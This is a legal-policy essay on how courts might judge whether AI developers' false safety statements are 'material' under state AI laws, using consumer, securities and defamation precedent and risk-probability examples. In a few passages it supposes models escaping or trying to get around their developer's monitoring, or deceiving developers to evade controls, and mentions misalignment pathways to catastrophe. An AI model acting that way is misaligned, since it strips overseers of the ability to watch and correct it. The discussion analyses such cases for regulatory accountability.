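Developers have two good objections to using an official as the reader. The first is that most of their statements are addressed to other people, such as a podcast audience. This is a reason to consider other readers as well, but officials do read system cards and listen to interviews, and a false statement can mislead them there too. The second is that an official in an emergency or financial agency may not know enough about AI to recognise an important test result. This objection is easier to answer, because a reasonable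 official who doesn't understand a result would ask someone who does.

### A customer

In consumer-protection law, the reader is a consumer, who clearly has a decision to make. Under a policy statement from the federal agency that polices deceptive advertising (FTC, 1983), a misleading claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. If a seller directs a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

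State consumer law is similar. California courts ask whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the fact in deciding what to do in the transaction. New York courts ask whether the practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances. Customers can also care about more than how well a product works. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", even if foreign-made locks would have worked just as well. Similarly, a company might refuse to buy from a developer that takes risks with strangers' lives.

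Some signs suggest that the legislatures had customers in mind. California's findings mention protecting consumers. California and New York also put their AI laws in the same codes as their general bans on deceptive business practices, which their attorneys general enforce regularly.

This test may catch both too much and too little. Every statement that the clause covers is about safety, so if a court borrowed the FTC's presumptions, almost every false statement would be material, and the word "materially" would exclude very few. Yet many important statements have no customer to mislead, because the laws also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Even when a model is on sale, most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not the ones choosing whether to buy it. For example, a law firm that uses a model to review contracts may not care whether the same model could help someone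 else make nerve gas.

### The public, experts and investors

The legislatures named the public alongside the government, and they required developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports "clearly and conspicuously". This wording is a strong argument for asking what an ordinary member of the public would consider important. The objection is that public opinion varies too much to give a usable answer, since some people think any risk of catastrophe is intolerable and others think the whole subject is science fiction.

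An ordinary reader also often has no decision to make based on the statement. Defamation law does not require one because a worse opinion of the victim is itself the harm. The AI laws are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, but California's findings also mention public trust, so an attorney general could argue that a false belief about a developer is itself harmful. The more concrete argument is that members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, and false reassurance might stop them from recognising one.

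A technical expert would understand a system card best. Illinois gives some support for choosing the expert as the reader. Its General Assembly required developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which suggests that it expected skilled people to check them. But experts are hard to fool. If a developer says that 50 refusals in a row prove that its model can never help to build a weapon, an expert will see at once that they do not, while a legislator may believe the claim. Experts may also take a strong interest in details that would not change anyone's response. They are therefore more useful as witnesses to explain to a court what an error means than as the readers whose reaction decides the case.

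More case law supports choosing investors than any other reader. However, all three states provide that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. An analysis for the California Assembly lists this among the exemptions that amendments added to the bill. If a model's misconduct cuts a company's market value by $5 billion but injures nobody and causes no other damage, it is not a catastrophe under these laws. The rule doesn't mention who reads a safety statement, so it doesn't exclude investors outright. But it would be odd to measure the importance of a statement about catastrophic risk by its effect on share prices when the legislatures excluded that effect from the definition of a catastrophe. Investors might even welcome news that a model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, since such a model is probably good at profitable work too.

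### What can an official decide?

In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements on federal housing loan documents, one of the questions the U.S. Supreme Court used was "what decision was the agency trying to make?" (quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw). The agency in that case had an obvious interest in what the documents said, and in *Hoeper*, the TSA could turn a plane around. But none of the three AI laws lets the state approve a model before release or take it off the market. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, but the ownership and contact details in that statement have nothing to do with whether the developer's models are safe.

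A developer could therefore argue that its false statement was immaterial because the state couldn't have stopped the model. If applied consistently, this argument would deprive the clause of most of its effect. The legislatures prohibited materially false statements even though they knew they had created no power to block models, so they must have thought that such statements could matter to something other than a decision to block a model.

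Federal courts also no longer require that a false statement bear on a single formal decision. In *US v. Moore* (2010), a defendant had signed a false name on a Postal Service delivery form. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a lie can be material to "a discrete decision or any other function of the agency". When the lawyer Michael Sussmann was prosecuted for allegedly lying to the FBI, his defence argued that the only relevant decision was whether to open an investigation, which his statement could not have affected. In *US v. Sussmann* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the broader test and refused to dismiss the charge, though a jury later acquitted him.

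Other courts may want the statement tied to a more specific decision. JD Supra reports that the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed a defendant's convictions because the evidence did not show that a false statement was material to any decision of the judge who received it. The court stressed that information can be relevant to an official and still be immaterial. An attorney general should therefore name a particular decision wherever possible, and some of the available decisions are much more convincing than others.

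**Investigating.** The attorney general has to decide whether to investigate a developer for breaking its own framework. If a system card falsely claims the developer ran a test its framework required, the truth would have revealed a violation. This is the strongest example, because the attorney general can sue over the violation. Similarly, in perjury law, false testimony is material if it could interfere with a grand jury's line of inquiry, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury*. But the state shouldn't be able to argue that a statement was material because officials would have investigated the lie itself. Every lie would then be material, and the three justices in *Kungys* rejected a very similar argument.

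**Emergency planning.** An emergency agency that learns that a model gives useful help with a pathogen can warn hospitals and laboratories, or review its own plans for an outbreak. It can also alert a more powerful body, since California and Illinois can pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office can pass both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies. New York's findings describe the government's role as monitoring, whereas California's also include "assess, and respond". A developer in New York might argue from this difference that the state's office is only meant to monitor, but the office's power to pass on a warning suggests that it should do more. Emergency planning is a good answer for false claims about what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, but a poor one for false claims about procedure, such as how often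 a safety committee meets.

**Changing the law.** California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's office must recommend any changes it thinks the law needs and can consider requiring more disclosure by regulation. Illinois's agency must also make recommendations. A false statement could clearly distort this work. But almost anything a developer says about AI risk could influence some future law, so asking whether a statement matters to these decisions hardly separates material statements from immaterial ones. This test is most convincing when the developer was addressing the decision directly, for example by testifying that a proposed reporting rule was unnecessary because the developer had never had an incident.

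The reader could be a customer, such as a state agency, deciding which models to use. This choice works well for sales presentations and product pages, but it has the limits already described.

**Whistleblowing.** California and Illinois protect employees who report problems, but a false statement can mislead these employees only if they depend on their colleagues' account. For example, a security engineer may rely on the system card for the results of the biology tests. Employees who could report a danger usually know the truth already, so the false statement gives them something to report instead of misleading them.

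Most false statements about tests, safeguards and incidents would matter to an investigation or to emergency planning. Some claims about a company's culture and values would not, but the state would find it hard to prove those claims material under any legal standard.

### Free speech and the choice of reader

The requirement of material falsity also comes from First Amendment law. Public officials who sue for defamation over their official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The Supreme Court has held that the falsehood must be material as well, so a speaker who gets the gist right isn't liable for minor inaccuracies. Congress copied the actual-malice wording into the airline law, so the Court required material falsity in *Hoeper*. It was interpreting that statute and did not hold that the Constitution requires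 the same protection whenever a company describes its own products.

The AI laws don't use the actual-malice wording. But they apply to testimony, essays and interviews about a heavily contested political question, and a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about having received military medals. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, contrasted that law with laws against lying to officials, which usually require materiality and target lies that interfere with the government's work.

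Some choices of reader are constitutionally safer than others. If the test is whether a false statement would matter to a safety official's response, the clause resembles the laws that Breyer had in mind. If the reader is a customer, the state can often rely on the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The FTC (2016) limits its policy on deceptive advertising to commercial speech for a similar reason, and much of what developers say to legislators and journalists would fall outside that category. The riskiest choice is a member of the public who is forming an opinion about AI, because the state would then be deciding which facts ought to matter in a political debate and punishing speakers who got them wrong. When a statute can be read in two ways, courts normally avoid the reading that raises serious constitutional doubts.

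A clearly defined reader also makes the law easier to obey. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the clause gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. *Know Your Audience* (2015), a law review article, similarly objects that under *Hoeper*, speakers' legal protection can depend on how well they predict an audience's interpretation. Both worries have some force, but a developer can work out in advance what an emergency official would need to know much more easily than it can predict what some member of the public might consider important.

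### Which reader to use

The best default reader is a reasonable safety official who can get expert advice and is deciding whether and how to respond to a catastrophic risk. This choice follows *Hoeper* closely, fits the purpose of the laws and gives the court a decision to examine. Because the legislatures also named the public, a court should accept a customer or another member of the public who had a real decision to make about the same risk, such as a hospital deciding whether a model is too dangerous to connect to its systems. The state should not have to show that the statement would matter to every possible reader.

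Because of the restriction to catastrophic risk, an error that matters to a customer may not matter to the emergency official. Suppose a developer trains a filter to block questions about making biological weapons. It says that the filter wrongly refuses only 1 in 1,000 legitimate biology questions, but the true figure is 1 in 20. A drug company whose scientists ask 2,000 such questions a day would expect two wrong refusals and get 100, which could easily decide which model it buys. As with the word "adulterous" in the Supreme Court's example, the other audience has little reason to care, since a filter that refuses too many legitimate questions doesn't make an attack any easier.

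The clause covers the claim's subject, which is how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so whether the claim is material depends on the choice of reader. It is probably material if the reader can be any customer, but probably not if the reader is the official. The second answer is better because the drug company has lost time and money, but nobody has misjudged the danger of a catastrophe. The company can seek a remedy under consumer or contract law.

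Now suppose the developer gets the other error rate wrong, saying that the filter lets through 1 in 1,000 dangerous questions when the true figure is again 1 in 20. The drug company's scientists may never notice. But out of 10,000 dangerous questions, the model would answer about 500 instead of 10, and an official who relied on the lower figure would badly underestimate how much the model was helping would-be attackers.

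## Reading the statement against everything else the reader knew

The developer that understated how many dangerous questions its filter lets through might reply that its system card had the correct figure, 1 in 20, all along. Under this "total mix" argument, the false figure may not have mattered if readers already had the truth. Courts sometimes accept the argument, but a company has to show more than that the truth was available somewhere.

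### What was available on the day

Whether a statement is material depends on the circumstances when it was made, according to *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company* (2000), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Anyone checking a statement should therefore collect what the developer and others had published by that day, in the versions online at the time.

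The published framework may be out of date, because a large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to it. Suppose that on 1 June a developer drops its promise to have outsiders test every model, and it publishes the change on 28 June. On 10 June an executive says that the company is following its framework. The statement is true of the new version, but anyone who checked the website that day would conclude that outsiders were still testing every model.

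The two sides will disagree about what the rest of the record adds:

| Source | Why the developer would rely on it | How the attorney general would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | It explains the limits of the testing | It promises tests, so readers assume that the developer ran them |
| System card | It contains the correct result | Few readers get past the summary |
| Blog posts and executives' remarks | One of them includes the missing caveat | The others repeat the false claim to a larger audience |
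| Outside evaluations | An independent tester published the true result | The tester had an earlier version of the model, or the developer disputed the findings |
| Press reports | Journalists had already exposed the problem | The coverage was brief, old or about something else |

A court should consider everything the reader could reasonably have seen, including material that makes the statement more misleading. A developer can't rely on a careful blog post and leave out careless interviews.

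### When other information cures a falsehood

The closest precedent is a 1993 Second Circuit decision, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter as *United Paperworkers International Union v. International Paper Co* (1994). Shareholders were voting on whether International Paper should sign a set of environmental commitments. The board opposed signing and told them that the company was already at the "forefront" of environmental protection and had a "strong environmental compliance program". It did not mention that the company had pleaded guilty to felonies, some involving falsified environmental reports, or that the federal Environmental Protection Agency was trying to bar the company from government business for three years.

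The company argued that shareholders could have learned the facts from the press, its annual report, or its Form 10-K, a yearly filing with the SEC, but the court disagreed. The company had to put the resolution to shareholders again, even though it had won less than 6% of the vote.

The court accepted that courts may presume readers know about something the national media have covered heavily. But International Paper could point to only eight articles, about its legal troubles in two states, and all but one were more than six months old when the board made its claims.

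*Ganino* adds that corrective information must reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counterbalance the false statement. Citizens Utilities had allegedly reported $10.1 million of fees from 1995 as income for 1996. The company that paid the fees had disclosed the true dates in its own SEC filings a month before the first disputed statement. The court refused to assume that this disclosure had corrected what Citizens' investors believed. Mustokoff and Mazzeo point to two more recent appeals decisions that show how hard this defence is to prove.

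An outside evaluator's report that a model failed a safety test may be like those filings if hardly anyone reads it. Front-page coverage in the week of release might be enough, unless the developer denied the story and readers believed the denial. A safety official knows without any publicity that testing can't find every danger, so leaving out that caveat will rarely be material.

International Paper's annual report mentioned the guilty plea and a $2.2 million fine, but only about 20 pages after an upbeat section on the environment, in a financial discussion between accounting changes and inflation. The court thought it a close question whether to count this passage at all, but didn't have to decide because the passage left out too much. Readers could have assumed, for example, that the offences were minor, even though the fine was the second largest ever under the hazardous-waste laws.

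The court also said that the same disclosures would probably have been adequate if they had appeared in the proxy statement and the board hadn't boasted. So a more sweeping claim needs a stronger correction. A developer that announces on page 1 that it found no significant risk needs a prominent and specific correction, while one that calls its results mixed and refers readers to page 90 may not need any.

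Someone who reads the false claim needs a reason to look further and a way to tell where to look. If the reader has both, a long system card is not a problem in itself. International Paper's proxy statement mentioned the annual report only in general terms. The annual report offered the 10-K on the inside of its back cover but did not suggest that the 10-K contained anything more about the environment.

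It also doesn't help to warn that something might happen when it already has. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned investors that misuse of users' data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had improperly harvested the data of millions of users. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that shareholders had adequately alleged that the warning was false. The court said that Facebook's statements "directly contradicted" what the company knew, according to The D&O Diary (2023). The claim went ahead even though the breach had first become public in 2015, according to JD Supra.

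The court decided only whether the case could proceed. One judge dissented on this point, and the court rejected the claims about some of Facebook's other warnings. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed the appeal without deciding it.

The Justice Department argued in that appeal that such a warning can mislead even if harm to the business isn't certain to follow. This matters for AI because a model can evade its developer's controls without hurting anyone. Suppose a model escaped its developer's monitoring last month and did no damage, and the developer now warns that a catastrophe could follow if a model escaped its monitoring. The wording suggests that both the escape and the catastrophe are hypothetical, but the escape has already happened. An official who knew that would probably take the danger more seriously.

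A later correction doesn't make the original statement immaterial. *Ganino* cites an earlier case in which a company's overstatement of its earnings for one quarter was material even though it didn't affect the profit for the year. Neither case concerned a prompt retraction, but if materiality depends on the circumstances at the time, the same rule should apply to one. The California legislature also dropped its proposed cure period for minor violations.

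A quick correction should still reduce the penalty. It may also help show good faith, particularly for urgent incident reports, which all three laws allow developers to amend as they learn more. The laws forbid developers to "make" a false statement, so leaving a statement online after discovering an error in it may not count as making one, though linking to the old claim in a new post probably does.

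### Confidential filings

Suppose a developer says publicly that its models have never tried to get around its internal monitoring, but its latest confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services describes two attempts.

The truthful filing can't cure the statement for the public. International Paper would have sent its 10-K free to anyone who asked, and the court still said that documents a company hasn't distributed to shareholders should rarely count. The AI summaries are much harder to get, because *California SB 53* (2025) exempts them from the public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The annual report on safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services must publish won't cure the statement either, because it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

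The developer has a better argument if the reader is an official, since a few officials have read the accurate filing. But a county health officer or a state legislator normally sees only the public claim. Even the attorney general may not see the filing, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) only requires the office that receives the summaries to consider passing them on. A court should therefore imagine an official who knows only what is public, unless the developer made the statement to the agency that holds the filing. Otherwise a developer could mislead everyone else as long as it told one office the truth.

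The reverse case, in which the filing is misleading and the website is accurate, is harder to decide. Officials can read the website, but an agency has little reason to check a summary written for its own use against a 200-page system card. If the two conflict, it may assume that the confidential version is franker. The public document should cure the misleading filing only if the filing refers to the relevant passage or the agency clearly already knew about it.

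A confidential filing may well help the state even though it can't help the developer. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that courts may compare companies' public claims with their reports to regulators, as a court did with the driverless-car company Cruise. In the monitoring example, the filing proves that the developer knew about the two attempts.

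### Redactions

The duty to describe redactions can stop a half-truth from misleading anyone. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model passed four biology tests and failed a fifth, redacts the fifth result to protect public safety. If it says it has withheld the result of one further test, readers know not to assume that the model passed everything. But if it says only that it has withheld details of its methods, readers will think they have all the results. That description makes the half-truth worse and is arguably a misleading statement itself.

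If fully describing what was removed would itself be dangerous, the developer can describe it in less detail. It can also limit its claims about the model, since it doesn't have to say that the model passed every test. The redaction rules don't exempt a document from the false-statement clause, and they don't permit a developer to hide a result just because it is embarrassing.

These rules apply only to documents that the laws require. An executive who mentions only the four good results in an interview gets little help from a redaction notice in the system card, because listeners have no sign that anything is missing.

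Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the attorney general can compare it with the published version. Starting in 2028, outside auditors will also see unredacted documents under the Illinois General Assembly's act. But the developer can redact the audit report before publishing it, so the public may never learn what the auditor knows.

### What an expert could work out

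In securities law, experts who see through a false statement can protect investors who don't, because the experts' trades keep the share price fair. Readers of a safety claim have no such protection. If a researcher notices from a footnote that a developer tested an old version of a model, a hospital administrator who read only the summary is still misled. If the researcher publicises the problem, the developer still has to show that the news reached readers with enough intensity and credibility to counter the misleading statement.

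An official who can ask experts for advice is better placed to spot a misleading statement, but only if something prompts the official to ask. A court should assume that the official knows what a competent adviser would notice on an ordinary reading of the document, but not what the adviser could find only by spending a week combining a table, a footnote and a chart.

### All four risk areas

Suppose a developer releases a model on 4 March with a 210-page system card. In the summary on page 3, the developer states that it tested the model in all four of its risk areas before release. A table on page 180, in the appendix "Evaluation logistics", lists the cyberattack tests as planned for 20 March.

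Pao and colleagues advise companies to watch for words like "all", which can turn a general assurance into a testable claim. This claim is false, and the question is whether page 180 cures it.

For a lay reader, the appendix doesn't correct the statement on page 3. A hospital administrator deciding whether to connect the model to patient records would want to know that nobody had tested it for cyberattacks, but nothing on page 3 gives them a reason to check an appendix on logistics.

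The claim is probably also material to a specialist at the Office of Emergency Services, though this case is harder. The developer would argue that the specialist reads appendices as part of the job and that the table is clear. But even a specialist uses a summary to decide what to check, and this summary lists no gap. A specialist who did find the table would have two conflicting statements and could not tell which was right without asking the developer.

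The answer for the specialist changes if page 3 refers to an appendix called "Tests not completed before release", because the official would then almost certainly find out about the incomplete tests. But the administrator might not follow the reference, and the state needs only one reader with a real decision to make. Writing "three of our four risk areas" on page 3 would be much safer.

Relying on the appendix could also hurt the developer. If the framework required cyberattack tests before release, the developer has supplied evidence of a separate violation on page 180, and the state doesn't have to prove materiality for that violation.

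## Weighing a small probability of a very large harm

A developer either ran its cyberattack tests or didn't, so a false claim about whether it ran them is fairly easy to assess. An error about the probability of a catastrophe can be much harder to assess, because the probability is usually small and the harm enormous. Under the probability-magnitude test from *Basic*, a court weighs the two together. This works well enough for mergers, but for catastrophes it can make either every error or almost no error material.

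### A tenfold error

Suppose a developer's published report implies a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that its model will contribute to an incident that kills 1,000 people. The developer's own estimate is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, meaning the yearly average over a very long period:

- published figure: 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 deaths a year
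- internal figure: 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

The absolute gap is 0.09 deaths a year, or about one death every 11 years. The developer's lawyer would say, correctly, that emergency agencies deal with plenty of hazards that kill more people than that. The attorney general would say, also correctly, that the developer hid nine-tenths of the risk, since the two figures differ by a factor of 10.

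*Basic* doesn't help to choose between these measures because the company in that case denied the merger talks altogether, so the error was as big as the event. An AI developer is more likely to admit a risk but understate it, in which case a court has to weigh the difference between the published risk and the true one.

Neither measure works on its own, as some variations on the example show:

| | Published yearly chance | True yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Gap in expected deaths a year | Ratio |
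|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Remote attack | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 0.000009 | 10 |
| Likely attack | 10% | 15% | 1,000 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 900 million | 8 billion | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The ratio is the same for the remote attack as for the original example, though no sensible official would change a plan because of the remote attack. The ratio also makes the error about the likely attack look minor, even though the developer left out 50 expected deaths a year. The absolute gap handles both cases better. But it makes the extinction error ten times as important as the original one, although nobody could measure the difference between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 900 million.

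### Everything or nothing

In securities cases, the magnitude of the harm is limited because a shareholder can't lose more than the price of the share. A one-in-a-million chance that a $30 share becomes worthless is an expected loss of 0.003 cents, which investors can ignore. The magnitude of a catastrophe has no such limit short of human extinction. An attorney general could argue that almost any safety claim, even one about how many people work on a safety team, bears slightly on the chance of extinction. If that were enough, every false statement that the clause covers would be material, and the word "materially" would be redundant.

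A court could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, but then almost no misstatement would be material. If it disregarded any yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, the tenfold error in the original example would not be material, and neither would stating a 1 in 1,100 chance as 1 in a million.

Developers could also get under a cut-off by dividing up the risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* examines eight pathways by which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could cause a catastrophe. If each pathway had a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to one, each would fall below the cut-off, but the combined chance would be about 1 in 250. A court should add up related risks before deciding that they are remote, much as the SEC's staff tell companies to consider their errors together as well as individually.

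Ignoring small probabilities would also defeat the laws' purpose. The New York State Legislature wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", so it evidently expected the size of a possible disaster to matter.

### What developers publish instead of probabilities

The original example assumes a numerical probability, which developers rarely have. Nobody can calculate one from the frequency of past AI catastrophes, and a good record with one model may be weak evidence about a more capable one released a few months later. The estimate also depends on unknowns such as whether an attacker will try, how much the model would help them and whether the safeguards would stop them. Lawyers may also prefer to describe the risk in words, since a precise figure is easier to prove false.

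Anthropic's August report defines misalignment risk as expected catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The company breaks this risk into the probability of a kind of misalignment, the harm expected if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The company mostly grades them in words, such as "low" and "very unlikely".

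The overall ratings are also given in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated four kinds of risk, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

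Individual employees are sometimes more willing to give numbers. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one such figure. The researcher was talking about where AI may lead, while Anthropic's reports rate its current models, so the figure doesn't contradict the company's ratings. Critics who compare the two would need to show that they describe the same risk.

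Developers publish many numbers about what their models can do. Mowshowitz reports that the publicly known Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, and that an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. A court can't convert that difference of 12.5 percentage points into expected deaths, but it can ask what the developer would have done differently at the higher score.

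### Thresholds and required safeguards

A large developer has usually decided in advance how much risk matters, through the thresholds and safeguards in its framework. If a false statement misreports whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, the developer will struggle to call the error trivial, because it chose the threshold itself. The court also doesn't need to estimate the probability of harm.

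The comparison is clearest when crossing the threshold changes the safeguards. In February, Anthropic applied two levels of protection against chemical and biological misuse. The lower level, ASL-2, included training the model to be harmless and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The higher level, ASL-3, added real-time classifiers that filter conversations for dangerous content, a search for ways to bypass them, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Suppose a developer with a similar scheme misreports a biology test and therefore keeps a model at the lower level. An official who knew the true result would know that the public was using a dangerous model without the filters. The error is material even if nobody knows whether it raised the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

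An error can also hide that a required safeguard wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August report disclosed such a gap, lasting from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report, published during the gap, had listed the classifiers among the company's protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". An official would probably have wanted to know about the gap, given its length and the number of conversations. Anthropic could answer that contractors are a smaller and more identifiable group than the public, so an attacker was less likely to be among them. If the company didn't know about the gap in February, the good-faith exception may protect it, but the gap is no less important.

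Thresholds are also an imperfect measure, partly because a model can cross one without being very dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement was about a judgement and doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone.

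But if a developer knows that its model has crossed an early warning threshold and denies it, the fact that the risk was still low should not make the denial immaterial. An early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is low. The developer could have disclosed the crossing and explained why it wasn't worried.

A more serious difficulty is that developers write their own thresholds and can change them. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the revised weapons threshold depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He also expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If an error could be material only when a model crossed a threshold, developers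 would have a reason to make their thresholds high or vague.

Crossing a threshold should therefore be strong evidence that an error is material, but an error that doesn't cross one can still matter. Suppose the threshold on a test of bioweapons knowledge is 50%, and a developer reports 5% when the model scored 45%. Both scores are below the threshold, but the true score is much closer to it. An emergency planner might care more about that error than about a reported 49% when the model scored 51%, especially if the score varies by a few points between runs.

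### Large factors and hidden uncertainty

If no threshold applies, the next thing to consider is the ratio, as long as the true risk is large enough to be worth an official's attention. New York's law gives some support for considering changes in risk as well as its level. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody gets hurt.

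The tenfold error in the original example is probably material, because an official who ranks hazards by expected deaths would rank this one much higher. The extinction error isn't material, because 1 in 900 million is only 1.1 times 1 in 1 billion, and no one could use evidence to tell them apart. But a large ratio can't be a minimum requirement for materiality. When a risk is already high, as in the example of the likely attack, even a factor of 1.5 can matter a great deal.

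No court has said by how large a factor a published probability must differ from the developer's own estimate to be material, and the answer should depend on how good the estimates are. If the developer's staff think the chance could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, a published figure of 1 in 100,000 is within their range, but presenting it as a firm number could mislead readers.

A developer that hides its uncertainty can greatly understate the expected harm. Suppose staff are 90% confident in an analysis that puts the chance of the harm at 1 in 100,000, but think there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The average is (0.9 × 1/100,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000), or about 1 in 9,200. If the developer publishes 1 in 100,000, it has truthfully given its most likely figure but understated expected deaths by a factor of almost 11. The statement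 is a half-truth, and probably a material one, because it omits the possibility that the analysis is wrong, which accounts for nearly all of the risk.

Nobody can work out the factor from a verbal rating, because a move from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk has doubled or that it is a hundred times higher. A court can still look at why the developer changed the rating. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the report as saying that the company thought its specific claims supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. So a one-step change can mean that the danger has grown, that the evidence has weakened, or both. If a developer published "very low" after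 its staff had settled on "low", an official would want to know which of these the developer had left out.

A rating can also be right when the support for it is weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in that rating because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

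Anthropic had published the arguments that METR criticised, so readers could judge them. If a developer instead claimed to have evidence that it didn't have, the claim could be material even if the rating turned out to be correct, as with the studies that Matrixx never carried out. The same goes for a developer that gives the wrong reason for a low rating, because a risk that is low thanks to good safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, while one that is low because the model isn't capable enough probably won't.

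A developer can also make an outside review sound more thorough than it was. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light assessment of one part of the August report, based only on the company's internal version of the report. If a developer cited a review like that as an independent inspection of its models, an official would think outsiders had checked far more than they had.

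Smaller overstatements of evidence are harder to judge. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and amended it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The changelog doesn't mention any change to the risk rating. Whether a mistake like this is material depends mostly on what the untested components do. If they only store records, it would matter little if an official believed the test covered them. If one of them controls which alerts reach a human, the official would think the system was much better tested than it was.

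### Fifty people and $1 billion

The laws contain one fixed measure of magnitude, the minimum of 50 people or $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer therefore can't dismiss an error about an attack on 60 people by pointing out that a pandemic would be worse.

The figures are less useful for comparing harms above the minimum. An attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 million are both catastrophes under the laws, but if each has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths per year are 0.006 for the first and 600 for the second. The minimum is also partly arbitrary. An earlier version of California's bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

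The laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so dividing $1 billion by 50 doesn't give the legislatures' view of what a life is worth. The result, $20 million a death, would value the gap in the original example at $1.8 million a year.

The minimum is more useful as another threshold. Suppose a developer says that the worst plausible attack using its model would injure 30 people, when its staff estimated 300. The developer has wrongly told readers that the danger is too small for these laws to cover. This is similar to an accounting error that turns a loss into a reported profit.

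Developers may also use "catastrophic" for much larger harms than the law does. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic said it was using the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it addressed the definition in California's law in separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under that law but might hardly affect a rating of this kind. Anyone who reads the footnote would know this, but if an executive repeated the rating to a state legislator without the explanation, the legislator could easily take it to cover attacks that kill hundreds.

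### Whether the risk must be "material" first

A false statement about a catastrophic risk can be immaterial, even though the definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". An attorney general might argue that this definition makes any false statement about such a risk material, but that confuses the size of the risk with the importance of the error. If a developer says it asked its model 510 questions in a bioweapons test when it actually asked 500, the error is trivial even if the risk is grave.

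The clause probably covers false denials of small risks too. A developer might argue the opposite, that a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 isn't a material risk and so an error about it can't be material, but this wouldn't take the statement outside the clause.

But the developer's point has some merit as an argument about how much an error matters, because the ratio needs a lower limit. If the true risk is too remote to be "material" under the definition, as with the remote attack, a tenfold error about it shouldn't count. The court has to apply this limit to the true risk, because otherwise a developer could escape liability by understating the risk enough.

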